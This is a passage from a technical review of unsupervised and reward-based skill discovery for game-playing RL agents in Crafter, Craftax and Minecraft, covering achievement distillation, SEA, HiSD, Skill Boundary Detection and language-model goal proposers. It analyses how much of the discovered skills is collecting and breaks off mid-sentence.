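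In Minecraft, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded play to obtain diamonds, using tasks and rewards labeled from events in the recordings. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed sequence of 25 tasks during evaluation, so it has no equivalent of Director's manager, which discovers what to do next. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) tests another agent, ResDreamer, in Minecraft and compares it with methods including PTGM. PTGM does select high-level goals, but its goal-selecting policy is pretrained on large datasets.

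*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on goals for particular inventory counts. Its non-hierarchical agent learns to reach goals from a list the researchers wrote for Craftax-Classic. The list appears to include a separate goal for every count from one to nine of each of the six materials, which makes 54 goals. It has only six goals for tools.

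After a billion steps, the agent could reach nine pieces of wood or nine saplings in 98% of attempts at each. It made a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts, but its success rates for an iron pickaxe and an iron sword were both 0.00. A trained agent can therefore learn to fill its inventory with wood if the goal requires it, much more easily than it can learn to make iron tools. A manager that prefers distant but achievable goals, as Director's often did, might select large stocks simply because the agent can learn to collect them.

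The list also shows how easily a count of goals can mislead. It separates materials by quantity, so it contains nine material goals for every tool goal before the agent has learned anything. If researchers tally Director's goals, they should report both how many different materials the goals show and how often a goal only adds more of the same material.

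## Achievement distillation: skills learned from rewarded milestones

*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) introduced achievement distillation, which treats every +1 reward in Crafter as a sign that the agent has just reached a milestone. It trains the agent to predict which milestone comes next, without telling it what the milestones are called or how many there are. Director's manager also learned from Crafter's task reward, but Director did not treat the moments when a reward arrived differently from any others.

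### What an ordinary agent's encoder contains

Moon and colleagues started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO has no planner or world model, and in Hafner's tests it scored only 4.6% on Crafter. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports 4.8% for a similar agent. Moon and colleagues used a larger network and normalised its internal signals and the values it learned to predict. These changes alone raised their PPO agent's score from 8.2% to 15.6%, slightly above the 14.8% they measured for DreamerV3.

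Moon and colleagues then measured how much information about the next achievement was in the output of this agent's encoder, the part of the network that turns each image into 1,024 numbers. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict from those numbers which of the 22 achievements would come next. They used 50,000 moments of an expert agent's play for training and 10,000 others for testing.

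The classifier predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for uniform guessing. Some of these predictions are probably easy, since an agent with a wood pickaxe and no stone in its inventory is likely to collect stone next. But the median probability the classifier gave the correct answer was only 0.24, and Moon and colleagues set out to make the encoder more informative.

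### Linking each step to the next achievement

Suppose an agent unlocks Collect Wood at step 40 and Place Table at step 70. Place Table is then the next achievement for every step from 41 to 70. The network represents each step by combining the image with the chosen action. Training makes the representations of steps 41 to 70 more similar to the representation of placing the table, and makes that of a randomly chosen step from the same episode less similar to it. This is called contrastive learning because the network learns by comparing a correct pair with an incorrect one.

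The representation of an achievement $g$ is the change in the encoder's output when the agent unlocks it:

$$\nu(g) = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t),$$

scaled to length one. Here $\phi(s_t)$ is the encoder's output just before the achievement and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ its output just after. For Collect Wood, the most consistent change in the image is a new icon in the inventory. With $\psi(s_t,a_t)$ for the representation of a step, $g_t^+$ for its next achievement and $t'$ for the randomly chosen step, the loss is

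$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\psi(s_t,a_t)^\top \nu(g_t^+)/\lambda}}{e^{\psi(s_t,a_t)^\top \nu(g_t^+)/\lambda} + e^{\psi(s_{t'},a_{t'})^\top \nu(g_t^+)/\lambda}}\right].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If both steps are equally similar to the achievement, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it falls towards zero as the correct step becomes much more similar than the other.

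The randomly chosen step may also lead to the same achievement. In a 200-step episode, a random step falls between 41 and 70 about 15% of the time. The formula doesn't exclude these cases, so the training signal is somewhat noisy.

Changing the encoder could also damage the policy, which depends on it, so Moon and colleagues penalise any change this training makes to the agent's action probabilities or estimates of future reward.

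### Matching achievements across episodes

Every episode of Crafter takes place in a new world, so the representation of cutting wood might include irrelevant details, such as a nearby lake. To remove them, the method finds the same achievement in two episodes and trains the encoder to represent both occurrences similarly. The achievements are unlabeled, and the method can't reliably match them by the order in which they occur.

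Imagine that one episode unlocks Collect Wood, Place Table, Collect Sapling and Place Plant, in that order. Another unlocks Collect Sapling, Collect Wood, Place Plant and Place Table. The method calculates a cost for each possible pair, equal to one minus the cosine similarity of the two representations. With invented but plausible numbers, the costs might be:

| First episode ↓ / second episode → | Collect Sapling | Collect Wood | Place Plant | Place Table |
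|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Wood | 0.9 | **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Place Table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.1** |
| Collect Sapling | **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Place Plant | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.1** | 0.9 |

Pairing the events by position would match Collect Wood with Collect Sapling and get the other three wrong too, at a total cost of 3.6. The minimum-cost matching pairs every achievement with its counterpart, at a total cost of 0.4.

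Moon and colleagues find it with partial optimal transport, which assigns each pair a weight $T_{ij}$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} M_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\log T_{ij},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the cost and $\alpha$ is 0.05. No row or column of weights may add up to more than 1, and all the weights together must equal the number of achievements in the shorter episode. The method then keeps only pairs with a weight above 0.5. In the example, the four correct pairs have weights very close to 1. If several pairs had similar costs, the weight would spread among them and none might pass the threshold.

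The threshold matters when an achievement occurs in only one of the episodes and should stay unmatched. In an example from the paper, the procedure paired Defeat Zombie with Eat Cow and left Collect Wood unmatched when it used the ordinary PPO agent's representations. With the representations from achievement distillation, it paired identical achievements and left out those without a counterpart.

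### Back to the policy

Along with the encoding of the current image, the policy receives the representation of the achievement the agent unlocked most recently, which gives it a short memory of its progress. The same representation helps predict the next achievement, so the network learns which milestones tend to follow which.

Training alternates between two phases. The first is eight rounds of ordinary PPO, each with 4,096 steps of new experience. The second is six passes over the stored episodes to improve the encoder with the two contrastive losses. With a budget of one million steps, the second phase runs about 30 times.

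Achievement distillation produces a single policy, whose "skills" are the stretches of behaviour that lead from one milestone to the next. They aren't separate options that a planner could call. When Moon and colleagues repeated their classifier test on the new encoder, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 73.6%, and the median probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.24 to 0.75.

### Results in Crafter

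Moon and colleagues trained their agents for the benchmark's million steps, with ten random seeds per method. Their comparison includes SEA, the graph-based method described below:

| Method | Parameters | Score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement distillation | 9 million | 21.8% | 12.6 |
| Modified PPO | 4 million | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 201 million | 14.8% | 10.9 |
| LSTM-SPCNN (PPO with a memory and a different image network) | 135 million | 11.7% | 9.3 |
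| MuZero + SPR (planning by tree search) | 54 million | 4.4% | 8.5 |
| MuZero + SPR after pre-training | 54 million | 16.4% | 12.7 |
| SEA | 1.5 million | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 14.3 |

The MuZero figures come from that method's paper. Its pre-training used another 150 million steps of exploration with RND. A version of achievement distillation with only one million parameters scored 17.1%, more than any other agent in the table that had no pre-training.

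When the parts were added one at a time, predicting the next achievement within an episode raised the score from 15.6% to 19.0%, matching achievements across episodes raised it to 20.4%, and the memory raised it to 21.8%. The standard deviations were between 1.4 and 1.8 points, so the evidence for the first step is much stronger than for the other two. Improving the PPO agent raised the score more than distillation did. But in Heist, a game of keys and locks, the method raised the success rate from 29.6% to 71.0%.

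The paper shows success rates for individual achievements in a plot and gives figures in the text only for the hardest ones. The agent collected iron in just over 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3, and made iron tools in about 0.01%. Some runs found a diamond. The claim that the method unlocks all 22 achievements therefore means only that each occurred at some point in training. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reran the published code, but it also shows the individual rates only in a plot.

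### How much of this is collecting

Without those rates, we can only estimate an upper limit on the agent's collection share. An average reward of 12.6 means roughly 13 achievements per episode. Seven of Crafter's achievements are for collecting, if drinking is included, and the agent rarely managed two of them, iron and diamond. Collecting can therefore account for little more than five of the 13, or about 40%. That is close to DreamerV2's 40% and the human experts' 37%, and far below the reward-free agents' 72% and 59%.

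Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give much more detailed figures for another rewarded agent. They trained ordinary PPO in Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps and published all 22 success rates at seven points in training. The shares below are again this reference's own arithmetic:

| Training steps | Achievements per episode | Collection share, all 22 | Collection share without Wake Up or drinking |
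|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 2.1 | 41% | 70% |
| 983,000 | 5.0 | 42% | 48% |
| 10 million | 12.0 | 30% | 29% |
| 100 million | 17.3 | 31% | 29% |
| 100 billion | 20.8 | 31% | 29% |
| *Achievement list* | *22* | *32%* | *30%* |

The last column supports the earlier explanation that unskilled agents mostly collect because the tech tree starts with collecting. The reward stayed the same, but the collecting share fell from 70% to 29% as the agent learned to use what it gathered. Hafner's rewarded PPO agent and Rainbow, another standard learner, fit the same pattern, unlocking about five achievements per episode with collecting shares of 45% and 43% by this count.

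In the first row, the networks had gone through at most two rounds of learning, so the agent was still playing almost randomly. But its share was ten points above that of Hafner's random agent. The reward-free agents RND and Plan2Explore exceeded the random agent by only five or six points, and those gaps could easily be due to the same kind of difference. The comparison is rough because Naderi and colleagues report a single training run in a slightly different version of the game.

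These shares count kinds of material, not amounts. Naderi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about amounts by testing the critic, the network that predicts the agent's future reward. They took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only the inventories. In 89.1% of the episodes, the critic predicted less reward with the late inventory at both moments. The agent has no memory and can't see which achievements it has unlocked, so its inventory is the best available record of the rewards it has already earned. Late inventories contain tools as well as materials, and the test doesn't measure how much the agent gathers. But the result doesn't suggest that rewarding first unlocks teaches an agent to value a full inventory for its own sake.

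### Recovering the achievement graph

*Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (Zhou and Garg, 2023) introduces SEA, a method that, unlike achievement distillation, explicitly represents which milestones depend on which. SEA first needs recordings from an agent that already plays fairly well. Zhou and Garg trained one with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps, and it learned to unlock 17 achievements.

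SEA then uses the fact that Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so two rewards in the same episode must belong to different achievements. It trains a network to represent them as differently as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\det\big(\exp(-k\bar{D})\big),$$

where $\bar{D}$ contains the distances between all the achievements in an episode, divided by the largest, and $k$ is a constant. Suppose an episode has three achievements and the network gives two of them the same representation. The average distance may still be two-thirds of the maximum, but two rows of the matrix are identical, so the determinant is zero. The network can therefore do well only by separating all three. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the achievements into groups, and in Crafter the groups matched the real achievements almost perfectly.

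To find the dependencies, SEA counts how often one achievement comes before another. It treats $i$ as a prerequisite of $j$ if

$$\frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ came before } j}{\text{number of times } j \text{ occurred}} > 1-\epsilon.$$

For example, suppose that 1,000 recorded episodes include Collect Stone, and that Make Wood Pickaxe came first in 998 of them and Collect Drink in 600. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, only the pickaxe counts as a prerequisite. But if the recorded agent had always drunk before mining, SEA would count drinking too. Zhou and Garg acknowledge that an agent's habits can create such false links. After they removed redundant links, 11 of the graph's 272 entries differed from those in the true graph.

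Finally, SEA trains a separate sub-policy for each achievement. These sub-policies are much closer to options than anything in achievement distillation. A controller selects a target whose prerequisites the agent has met, and the sub-policy receives a reward only for that target. In 40% of its choices, the controller instead sends the agent to look for new achievements. False prerequisite links do little harm, because following them still leads to a workable order.

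In Zhou and Garg's tests, IMPALA never reached four of the achievements. SEA unlocked those four at an average rate of 49%, including diamonds at 4%, and scored 75.5% overall, against 38.5% for IMPALA. But Zhou and Garg had changed the game so that the agent couldn't lose health, and SEA used 500 million steps. When Moon and colleagues reran SEA in the original game with one million steps, it scored 1.2%, below random play. SEA depends on good recordings of gameplay, which an agent can't produce in one million steps.

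SEA's skills are also easy to count because each has its own cluster. Six of the 17 achievements in the recordings (35%) are for collecting. The share in Zhou and Garg's modified list of 21 achievements is 33%, so the method found collecting skills in about the same proportion as the designers had included them.

### In what sense the skills are unsupervised

Both methods are unsupervised only in that the agent isn't told which achievement a reward was for. The skills they can find still depend on Hafner's list of achievements. Neither method would have treated Place Stone as a milestone if he had left it out, and adding "hold nine pieces of wood" could have led both to find a stockpiling skill.

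SEA assumes that every reward in an episode is for something new, and a small change to a task's rewards can break that assumption. *CLAW* (2026), which uses a PPO agent based on achievement distillation to generate expert play, has one task that rewards only the first piece of wood and a "greedy" task that adds +1 for every further piece. SEA would handle the greedy task badly because it would try to represent the first and fifth pieces of wood as different achievements.

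Dividing behaviour by first unlocks also hides some of the collecting, so a count of milestones understates how much of an agent's activity is gathering. Only five of the ten items gathered on the shortest route to a diamond unlock an achievement. The agent gathers the other five on the way to a table, a furnace or a tool, so this gathering becomes part of a "Place" or "Make" skill.

Moon and colleagues say they haven't tested their method on an agent without any reward. They suggest developing a way to distinguish achievements without supervision and combining it with curiosity-driven exploration. But a novelty bonus usually gives the agent a little reward at every step and doesn't mark particular events. Someone would have to decide how large a bonus makes an event a milestone, and that choice could determine whether collecting a second piece of wood counts.

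### Rewarded agents in 2025 and 2026

Achievement distillation no longer has the best results at one million steps. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) introduced the first agent to exceed the human experts' average reward, scoring 67.4% of the maximum to their 65.0%. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, then reached 72.5%, about 16 of 22 possible points, compared with 57% for achievement distillation. Both newer agents learn a world model and were tested in Craftax-Classic.

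The human experts still score higher, at 50.5% against 35.6% for Kim and colleagues' agent. Part of the gap arises because the agent's score includes every training episode, even those from before it had learned to play, while its average reward covers only the end of training.

With far more training, Naderi and colleagues' agent unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes. The exceptions were collecting a diamond, at 42%, and eating a ripe plant, at 53%. At an earlier checkpoint, 69% of its episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, often when its food, water or energy was nearly gone. In a separate run, a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour and raised the success rates for the two hardest achievements. Full Craftax remains much harder, and there Kim and colleagues obtained only 7.1% of the maximum reward after a million steps.

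## Skills extracted from recordings of play

SEA needed Crafter's rewards to locate each milestone in a recording. Other methods use recordings without rewards. They look for moments when the player seems to switch activities, and treat each stretch between switches as an example of a skill. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Hierarchical Skill Discovery (HiSD), and tested it in Craftax and Minecraft. HiSD learns from images alone, without the player's actions. It is among the least supervised methods, but the recordings largely determine how many of its skills are for collecting.

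### From images to segments

HiSD first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers. For Craftax it uses principal component analysis, which keeps the 650 combinations of pixels that vary most. For Minecraft it uses MineCLIP, a network trained on video and text, which produces 512 numbers. The researchers choose $K$, the maximum number of skills.

HiSD then assigns every frame to one of the $K$ skills. Each skill has a prototype, a typical set of features, and the cost $C_{tk}$ measures how different frame $t$ looks from the prototype of skill $k$. The assignment is an optimal-transport problem, like the matching of achievements across episodes in achievement distillation. With $\Gamma_{tk}$ as the weight that connects frame $t$ to skill $k$, HiSD minimises

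$$\langle C,\Gamma\rangle + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{temp}}(\Gamma) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}_n \,\|\, q\big).$$

The first term adds up the visual mismatch between each frame and its assigned skill. The second penalises giving different skills to frames that are close together in time. Suppose an agent cuts wood for ten frames, and in the fifth a nearby rock makes the image look more like mining stone. With the first term alone, the fifth frame would be labelled as stone, but with the second term added, labelling all ten as wood gives a lower total.

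The third term compares the total weight each skill receives with a target $q$, which is typically equal for all skills. The target is a soft constraint, so a common skill can still take up more frames than a rare one. But if $\lambda$ is large, the term could split a long stretch of wood-cutting between two labels, and a count of the skills would then include an extra collection skill.

After solving the problem, HiSD labels each frame with the skill that has the largest weight and shrinks every run of identical labels to a single symbol. An agent that cuts wood for 30 frames and one that cuts wood for 300 therefore produce the same symbol. This makes the order of skills easier to compare between episodes, but removes most of the information that could distinguish fetching from stockpiling.

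### Sequitur on three short episodes

To find larger units, HiSD joins the symbols from all episodes into one sequence and compresses it with Sequitur, an algorithm that builds a grammar by replacing repeated patterns with rules. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols appears more than once in the grammar, Sequitur replaces each occurrence with a rule. It deletes any rule that has only one use left and puts the rule's contents back in its place, so every remaining rule is used at least twice.

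Suppose W stands for gathering wood, T for building a table and P for making a pickaxe, and three episodes produce W T W P / W T / W T W P. The slash marks the end of an episode, and HiSD allows it only in the top rule, $S$.

| Newly read | Grammar afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| W T W P | S → W T W P | No pair has appeared twice |
| / W T | S → A W P / A; A → W T | W T has appeared twice and becomes rule A |
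| / W T | S → A W P / A / A; A → W T | The new W T matches rule A |
| W | S → B P / A / B; B → A W; A → W T | A W has appeared twice and becomes rule B |
| P | S → C / A / C; C → A W P; A → W T | B P has appeared twice and becomes rule C; B now has only one use, so Sequitur deletes it |

The final grammar has two composite skills. Skill A gathers wood (W) and builds a table (T). Skill C performs A, gathers more wood and makes a pickaxe (P). Each episode can be drawn as a tree. The first episode's tree has C at the top, A, W and P below it, and W and T below A.

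Five of the ten symbols in these episodes stand for gathering wood, but only one of the three basic skills is gathering, and neither composite skill ends in it. So even with perfect segmentation, the proportion that is collecting depends on whether one counts occurrences, basic skills or composite skills.

Sequitur detects only exact repetition. If a segmentation error had turned the last episode into W T P W P, Sequitur could still have reused A, but it would not have formed rule C.

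### The tests in Craftax and Minecraft

Harvey and colleagues used 500 recorded episodes for each Craftax task, and another 500 for Minecraft. The Craftax episodes came from a planning program that played towards goals the researchers had written. The Minecraft episodes came from VPT, an OpenAI model that learned the game mostly by imitating videos of people playing, and they included wandering and unnecessary actions.

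HiSD was compared with two earlier methods for splitting demonstrations, CompILE (Compositional Imitation Learning and Execution) and OMPN (Ordered Memory Policy Network). All three received the number of skills. CompILE and OMPN also received the recorded actions and the correct order of the sub-tasks. CompILE also received the number of segments in each episode, and OMPN received the depth of the hierarchy.

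Harvey and colleagues scored the results against reference labels, which they made automatically from changes in the inventory and the game's record of interactions. The main measure, overlap, is the number of frames that a discovered skill shares with the true one, divided by the number of frames in either. If wood-gathering lasts from frame 1 to 10 and the method marks frames 3 to 12, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The table averages two versions of this score. One matches discovered skills to true skills separately in each episode, and the other uses a single matching for all episodes. The last two columns give the number of different trees among the 500 episodes.

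| Task | HiSD overlap | CompILE overlap | OMPN overlap | Trees from true labels | Trees from HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: wood and stone, any order | 63% | 76% | 75% | 9 | 9 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 45% | 30% | 1 | 36 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% | 32% | 27% | 7 | 47 |
| Craftax: six mixed goals | 62% | 56% | 49% | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft: all 44 skills | 31% | 6% | 14% | 293 | 500 |
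| Minecraft: 14 grouped skills | 38% | 6% | 14% | 151 | 500 |

HiSD did better than both alternatives on every task except the simplest, even though it had less information. Some of the differences are uncertain. On the fixed stone-pickaxe task, for example, the 95% confidence intervals for HiSD (±15 percentage points) and CompILE (±18) overlap. HiSD leads both methods more clearly in Minecraft and when the order of skills varies.

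The Minecraft comparison may have favoured HiSD for other reasons. Harvey and colleagues tuned HiSD's settings automatically but chose those of CompILE and OMPN by hand, because these two methods needed so much computing power. They also had to convert Minecraft's keyboard and mouse controls into 2,385 separate actions for CompILE and OMPN. Within each episode, OMPN labelled more individual frames correctly than HiSD, 54% against 51% on the grouped skills. However, frame accuracy is easier to raise by getting the most common skills right, and mining wood takes up much of the recordings.

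Providing the correct $K$ also helps HiSD. In a test with one random seed on the fixed stone-pickaxe task, it scored 78% with the correct value of five, compared with 40% with four, 47% with six and 76% with seven. Harvey and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and reducing it, using some measure of segmentation quality to decide when to stop, but they leave this to future work.

### No shared trees in Minecraft

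The grammar found no common structure in Minecraft. HiSD built a different tree for each of the 500 episodes, whether it used the full or the grouped labels. This is partly because VPT plays irregularly, since even the true labels produced 293 different trees with all 44 skills and 151 with the grouped skills.

Segmentation errors made this much worse. With all 44 skills, HiSD's trees averaged 283 nodes, compared with 23 for trees built from the true labels. Grouping the skills reduced HiSD's average to 84, compared with 21 for the true labels. Harvey and colleagues blame Sequitur's need for exact repetition, and suggest a probabilistic grammar that could treat two nearly identical sequences as versions of the same routine.

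The skills were still somewhat useful in later reinforcement learning. For each skill, the team trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions and turned it into an option. They also trained classifiers to predict when an option could start and, in Craftax, when it should stop. A PPO agent then learned to choose among the options. The composite skills from the grammar ran their parts in order.

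On a new Craftax task, which gave a reward of +1 for making a wooden pickaxe, an agent using HiSD's skill hierarchy came close to the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps. An agent limited to the game's basic actions failed, and one using skills from CompILE reached a reward of about 0.7. An agent using HiSD's basic skills without the hierarchy learned more slowly, but with all 500 demonstrations, both HiSD versions averaged 0.97 after 100,000 steps. On this task, the hierarchy therefore helped mostly by making learning faster.

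These options also needed many recordings that included actions. The hierarchy reached an average reward of 0.94 with 250 recordings, but results were erratic with 200 or fewer. With 50, every version failed completely, including those built from the true labels.

In Minecraft, the agent with HiSD's hierarchy collected a log about half the time, while agents using the true labels always succeeded. The classifiers for deciding when to stop an option were too unreliable to use, so basic options ran for a fixed maximum of 64 decisions. That limit doesn't show whether a skill is for fetching one log or building up a reserve.

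### The tasks and the collection share

Both skills in the wood-and-stone task are for gathering, so the collection share is 100%. The planner had to gather wood twice and stone twice, and it didn't need to make anything because the usual requirement for a pickaxe was removed. The stone-pickaxe tasks have five skills: gathering wood, building a table, making a wood pickaxe, gathering stone and making a stone pickaxe. Two of these are for gathering, so the share is 40%. The six mixed goals also involve five skills in total, probably including the same two for gathering.

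A perfect segmentation method would find exactly these shares, because the planner performed only what each goal required. The difference between 40% and 100% on two tasks in the same game reflects the goals the researchers wrote. It would be evidence about HiSD only if HiSD found more gathering skills than the recordings contained, and Harvey and colleagues don't report its errors by type of skill.

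The share of gathering also depends on whether segments or frames are counted. On the fixed stone-pickaxe task, the true labels give every episode the same nine-node tree, in which one node has seven branches, which implies seven segments per episode. If the planner made the table and each pickaxe once, the other four segments, or 57%, were for gathering. Gathering wood took up the most frames of any skill in every Craftax task except the one with only wood and stone.

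The modified Craftax world also removes much of what an agent could do besides collect and craft. It has no monsters or animals, and the agent's food, energy and health don't run down. The camera shows the whole 32-by-32-cell map, so the agent doesn't need to explore. Without creatures, it can't eat a cow or defeat a zombie or skeleton, and the list of actions also omits making a wood sword. Removing those four achievements from Crafter's 22 leaves at most 18, seven of them for collecting, which raises the list baseline from 32% to 39%.

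Researchers might learn more about collecting by applying HiSD to recordings of an agent trained without task reward. The method needs no actions or rewards, so it could sort the agent's behaviour into skills without anyone first deciding which behaviours to look for. Someone would still have to choose $K$ and label the resulting skills.

### Counting the Minecraft skills

The full Minecraft data have 44 skills, which Harvey and colleagues name after events in the game, such as mining an oak log. Their scheme for grouping similar skills names 37 of them:

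| Type of event | Skills | Does it add material to the inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mining logs | 6 | Yes |
| Mining types of stone, clay or gravel | 5 | Usually, though stone needs a pickaxe |
| Breaking leaves or vines | 7 | Rarely |
| Breaking grass, flowers and other plants | 10 | Sometimes |
| Mining coarse dirt | 1 | Yes |
| Crafting planks | 6 | It uses logs to make a new material |
| Using logs | 2 | No |

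If every kind of mining counts as collecting, the share is 29 of 37, or 78%. But mining in Minecraft means breaking a block, and a player may break leaves to reach a trunk, or dirt and grass to reach the stone underneath. Counting only logs, stone, clay and gravel gives 11 of 37, or 30%. Planks are also debatable, since they are both a product and a building material.

The labels also split log mining by tree species, with separate skills for acacia, birch, dark oak, jungle, oak and spruce. If Minecraft had only one kind of tree, there would be five fewer log-mining skills, even if the agent behaved the same way.

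Grouping removes most of this duplication. The paper has enough detail to identify 13 of the 14 groups. Seven of these (54%) are for mining, including one for breaking a table that the agent presumably placed itself, but only three (23%) are for mining logs, stone or coal. The other six are for walking, using a table, and crafting planks, sticks, a table and a wooden pickaxe. The group for mining logs also includes the two skills for using logs, which probably means placing them, so it isn't purely a collection skill.

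Most importantly, every episode stops once the agent holds two blocks of stone, before it can make stone tools, build a furnace or smelt iron. Stopping this early in the tech tree favours gathering, as it did in the earlier comparison of unskilled and skilled agents.

### The people behind VPT's play

VPT's training data also favour players who gather. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that OpenAI's team found videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and phrases about starting a new world. The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions included terms such as multiplayer, timelapse or animation. For the training set, they kept only clips from survival mode, where players have to find their own materials, and excluded creative mode, where materials are unlimited. These choices suited an agent meant to play survival mode, but they left out many people who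 play mainly to build.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a version of VPT that learned from 70,000 hours of human play and then trained with rewards for obtaining a diamond pickaxe. According to *GROOT* (2023), a paper on agents that follow video instructions, the reward-trained version starts looking for trees wherever it is placed. Harvey and colleagues refer only to OpenAI's pre-trained VPT models, so it isn't clear whether their player had this extra training. If it did, stopping at two stone blocks excluded a lot of tool-making, because the version in *Interpretability in Action* gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes.

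### Skill boundaries in the early game

*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for skills in recordings of people OpenAI hired to play Minecraft. Its method, Skill Boundary Detection, uses a model trained to predict a player's next action from the preceding images. The next action should be fairly easy to predict while the player continues one activity, and the prediction error should jump when the player changes activity.

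The model's loss on each action is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that action. The method cuts the recording wherever this loss exceeds its average since the last cut by more than a set amount. For example, if the model usually gives the player's action a probability of 50%, the loss is usually about 0.69. If the player suddenly stops chopping a tree and turns towards a sheep, the model might give that action a probability of only 1%, which raises the loss to 4.6. Deng and colleagues prove that such jumps distinguish changes of skill from ordinary play if players rarely change skills, usually act predictably within a skill and do something unusual when they switch.

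The method divided about 1,000 hours of recorded play into 130,000 segments of about 28 seconds each. Deng and colleagues then used the segments to retrain GROOT, which follows video examples, and STEVE-1, which follows text. Across 12 short tasks, the average relative improvement over the original agents was 64% for GROOT and 52% for STEVE-1. Improvements from a low starting point weigh heavily in these averages. On one task, for example, GROOT's success rate rose from 30% to 80%, a relative improvement of 167%.

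The main results also used game records of events such as mining an oak log, so they weren't entirely free of labels. But the event records seem to have added little. In a separate comparison with GROOT, prediction error alone gave an average score of 91.8, compared with 93.3 when the event records were added and 64.2 for the original method of cutting recordings at fixed intervals.

Deng and colleagues don't sort their 130,000 segments by type, so the share that involves collecting can't be calculated. Counting segments would also overstate some activities and understate others. Crafting doesn't involve sudden mouse movements, so its boundaries are hard to detect from prediction errors, and the method could merge making a table with the wood-cutting before it. Fighting, by contrast, produces many short segments. When the method uses event records, it treats repeated mining of the same block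 as one activity and marks only the last event, so mining five logs or 50 could count as one segment, much as in HiSD.

The choice of recordings probably matters more than any of this. Deng and colleagues used a set called "early game", with at least half of the play from the first 30 minutes, when a new player mostly has to gather. OpenAI's recordings also include free play, house building and attempts to get a diamond, and *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) trains a Minecraft agent on a mixture of these sets. Applying Skill Boundary Detection separately to the early-game and house-building recordings would directly test how much the player's aim affects the skills found. The house-building set should contain more placing, although builders who have to find their own materials may also stockpile more.

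## Skills proposed by language models

Recordings of play reflect the players' aims, and a language model's proposals can reflect what people have written about games. In ELLM (2023), OMNI (2024) and CODE-SHARP (2026), a language model proposes or selects goals, and an agent trains on them without the game's own reward. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) compares all three in Craftax-Classic and publishes every skill from one longer run in full Craftax. Collecting isn't consistently over-represented in these results. But it is hard to tell whose preferences the skills reflect, because the researchers' instructions shaped them at almost every stage.

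### ELLM, OMNI and Voyager

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced ELLM, which prompts a language model for goals that make sense in the agent's current situation. A second model converts each goal and a description of what the agent has achieved into vectors, and the agent's reward depends on how similar the vectors are. Rho and colleagues object that this similarity isn't a valid measure of distance and that the reward therefore lacks theoretical support.

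In Crafter, ELLM unlocked about six different achievements per episode, averaged over training and five random seeds. The main comparison, an "Oracle" that had the same preference for new goals but suggested every sensible goal available at each step from the game's real list, unlocked about nine. About 5% of the language model's suggested goals were impossible under Crafter's rules. RND and Plan2Explore, which had no language model, averaged about two achievements in the 2021 benchmark, but the set-ups differ too much for a close comparison. None of these averages separates collecting from other achievements.

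OMNI uses a language model to select skills worth practising next. It relies on the model's knowledge of what people find interesting to filter out goals that are new but pointless. This affects the order and amount of practice more than the content of each skill.

Voyager (2023) differs from all of these because its language model plays Minecraft directly, by issuing commands through a programming interface. Its developers measured progress by the number of distinct items it obtained. A lump of coal and a wooden pickaxe each count once, so the measure rewards variety and doesn't distinguish making from collecting. Since obtaining more kinds of items counts as progress, we should expect a system built around this measure to look focused on acquiring them.

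### A stone pickaxe, one condition at a time

In CODE-SHARP, each skill is a short Python program. It contains a success test and an ordered list of conditions that must hold before the agent attempts the skill itself. Each condition comes with another skill from the archive (the collection of skills found so far) that can make it true. The program for crafting a stone pickaxe looks like this:

| Part of the program | What it checks | Skill to run if the check fails |
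|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | The agent holds at least one piece of wood | MineWood |
| Condition 2 | The agent holds at least one stone | MineStone |
| Condition 3 | A crafting table is nearby | PlaceCraftingTable |
| Success test | The agent has a stone pickaxe or better | – |

At every step, the system looks for the first condition that fails and moves to the skill listed beside it. It then does the same with that skill's conditions, and continues until it reaches a skill whose conditions all hold. With $\sigma$ for a skill, $s$ for the state, and $u_i$ for the skill that can satisfy condition $c_i$, the rule is

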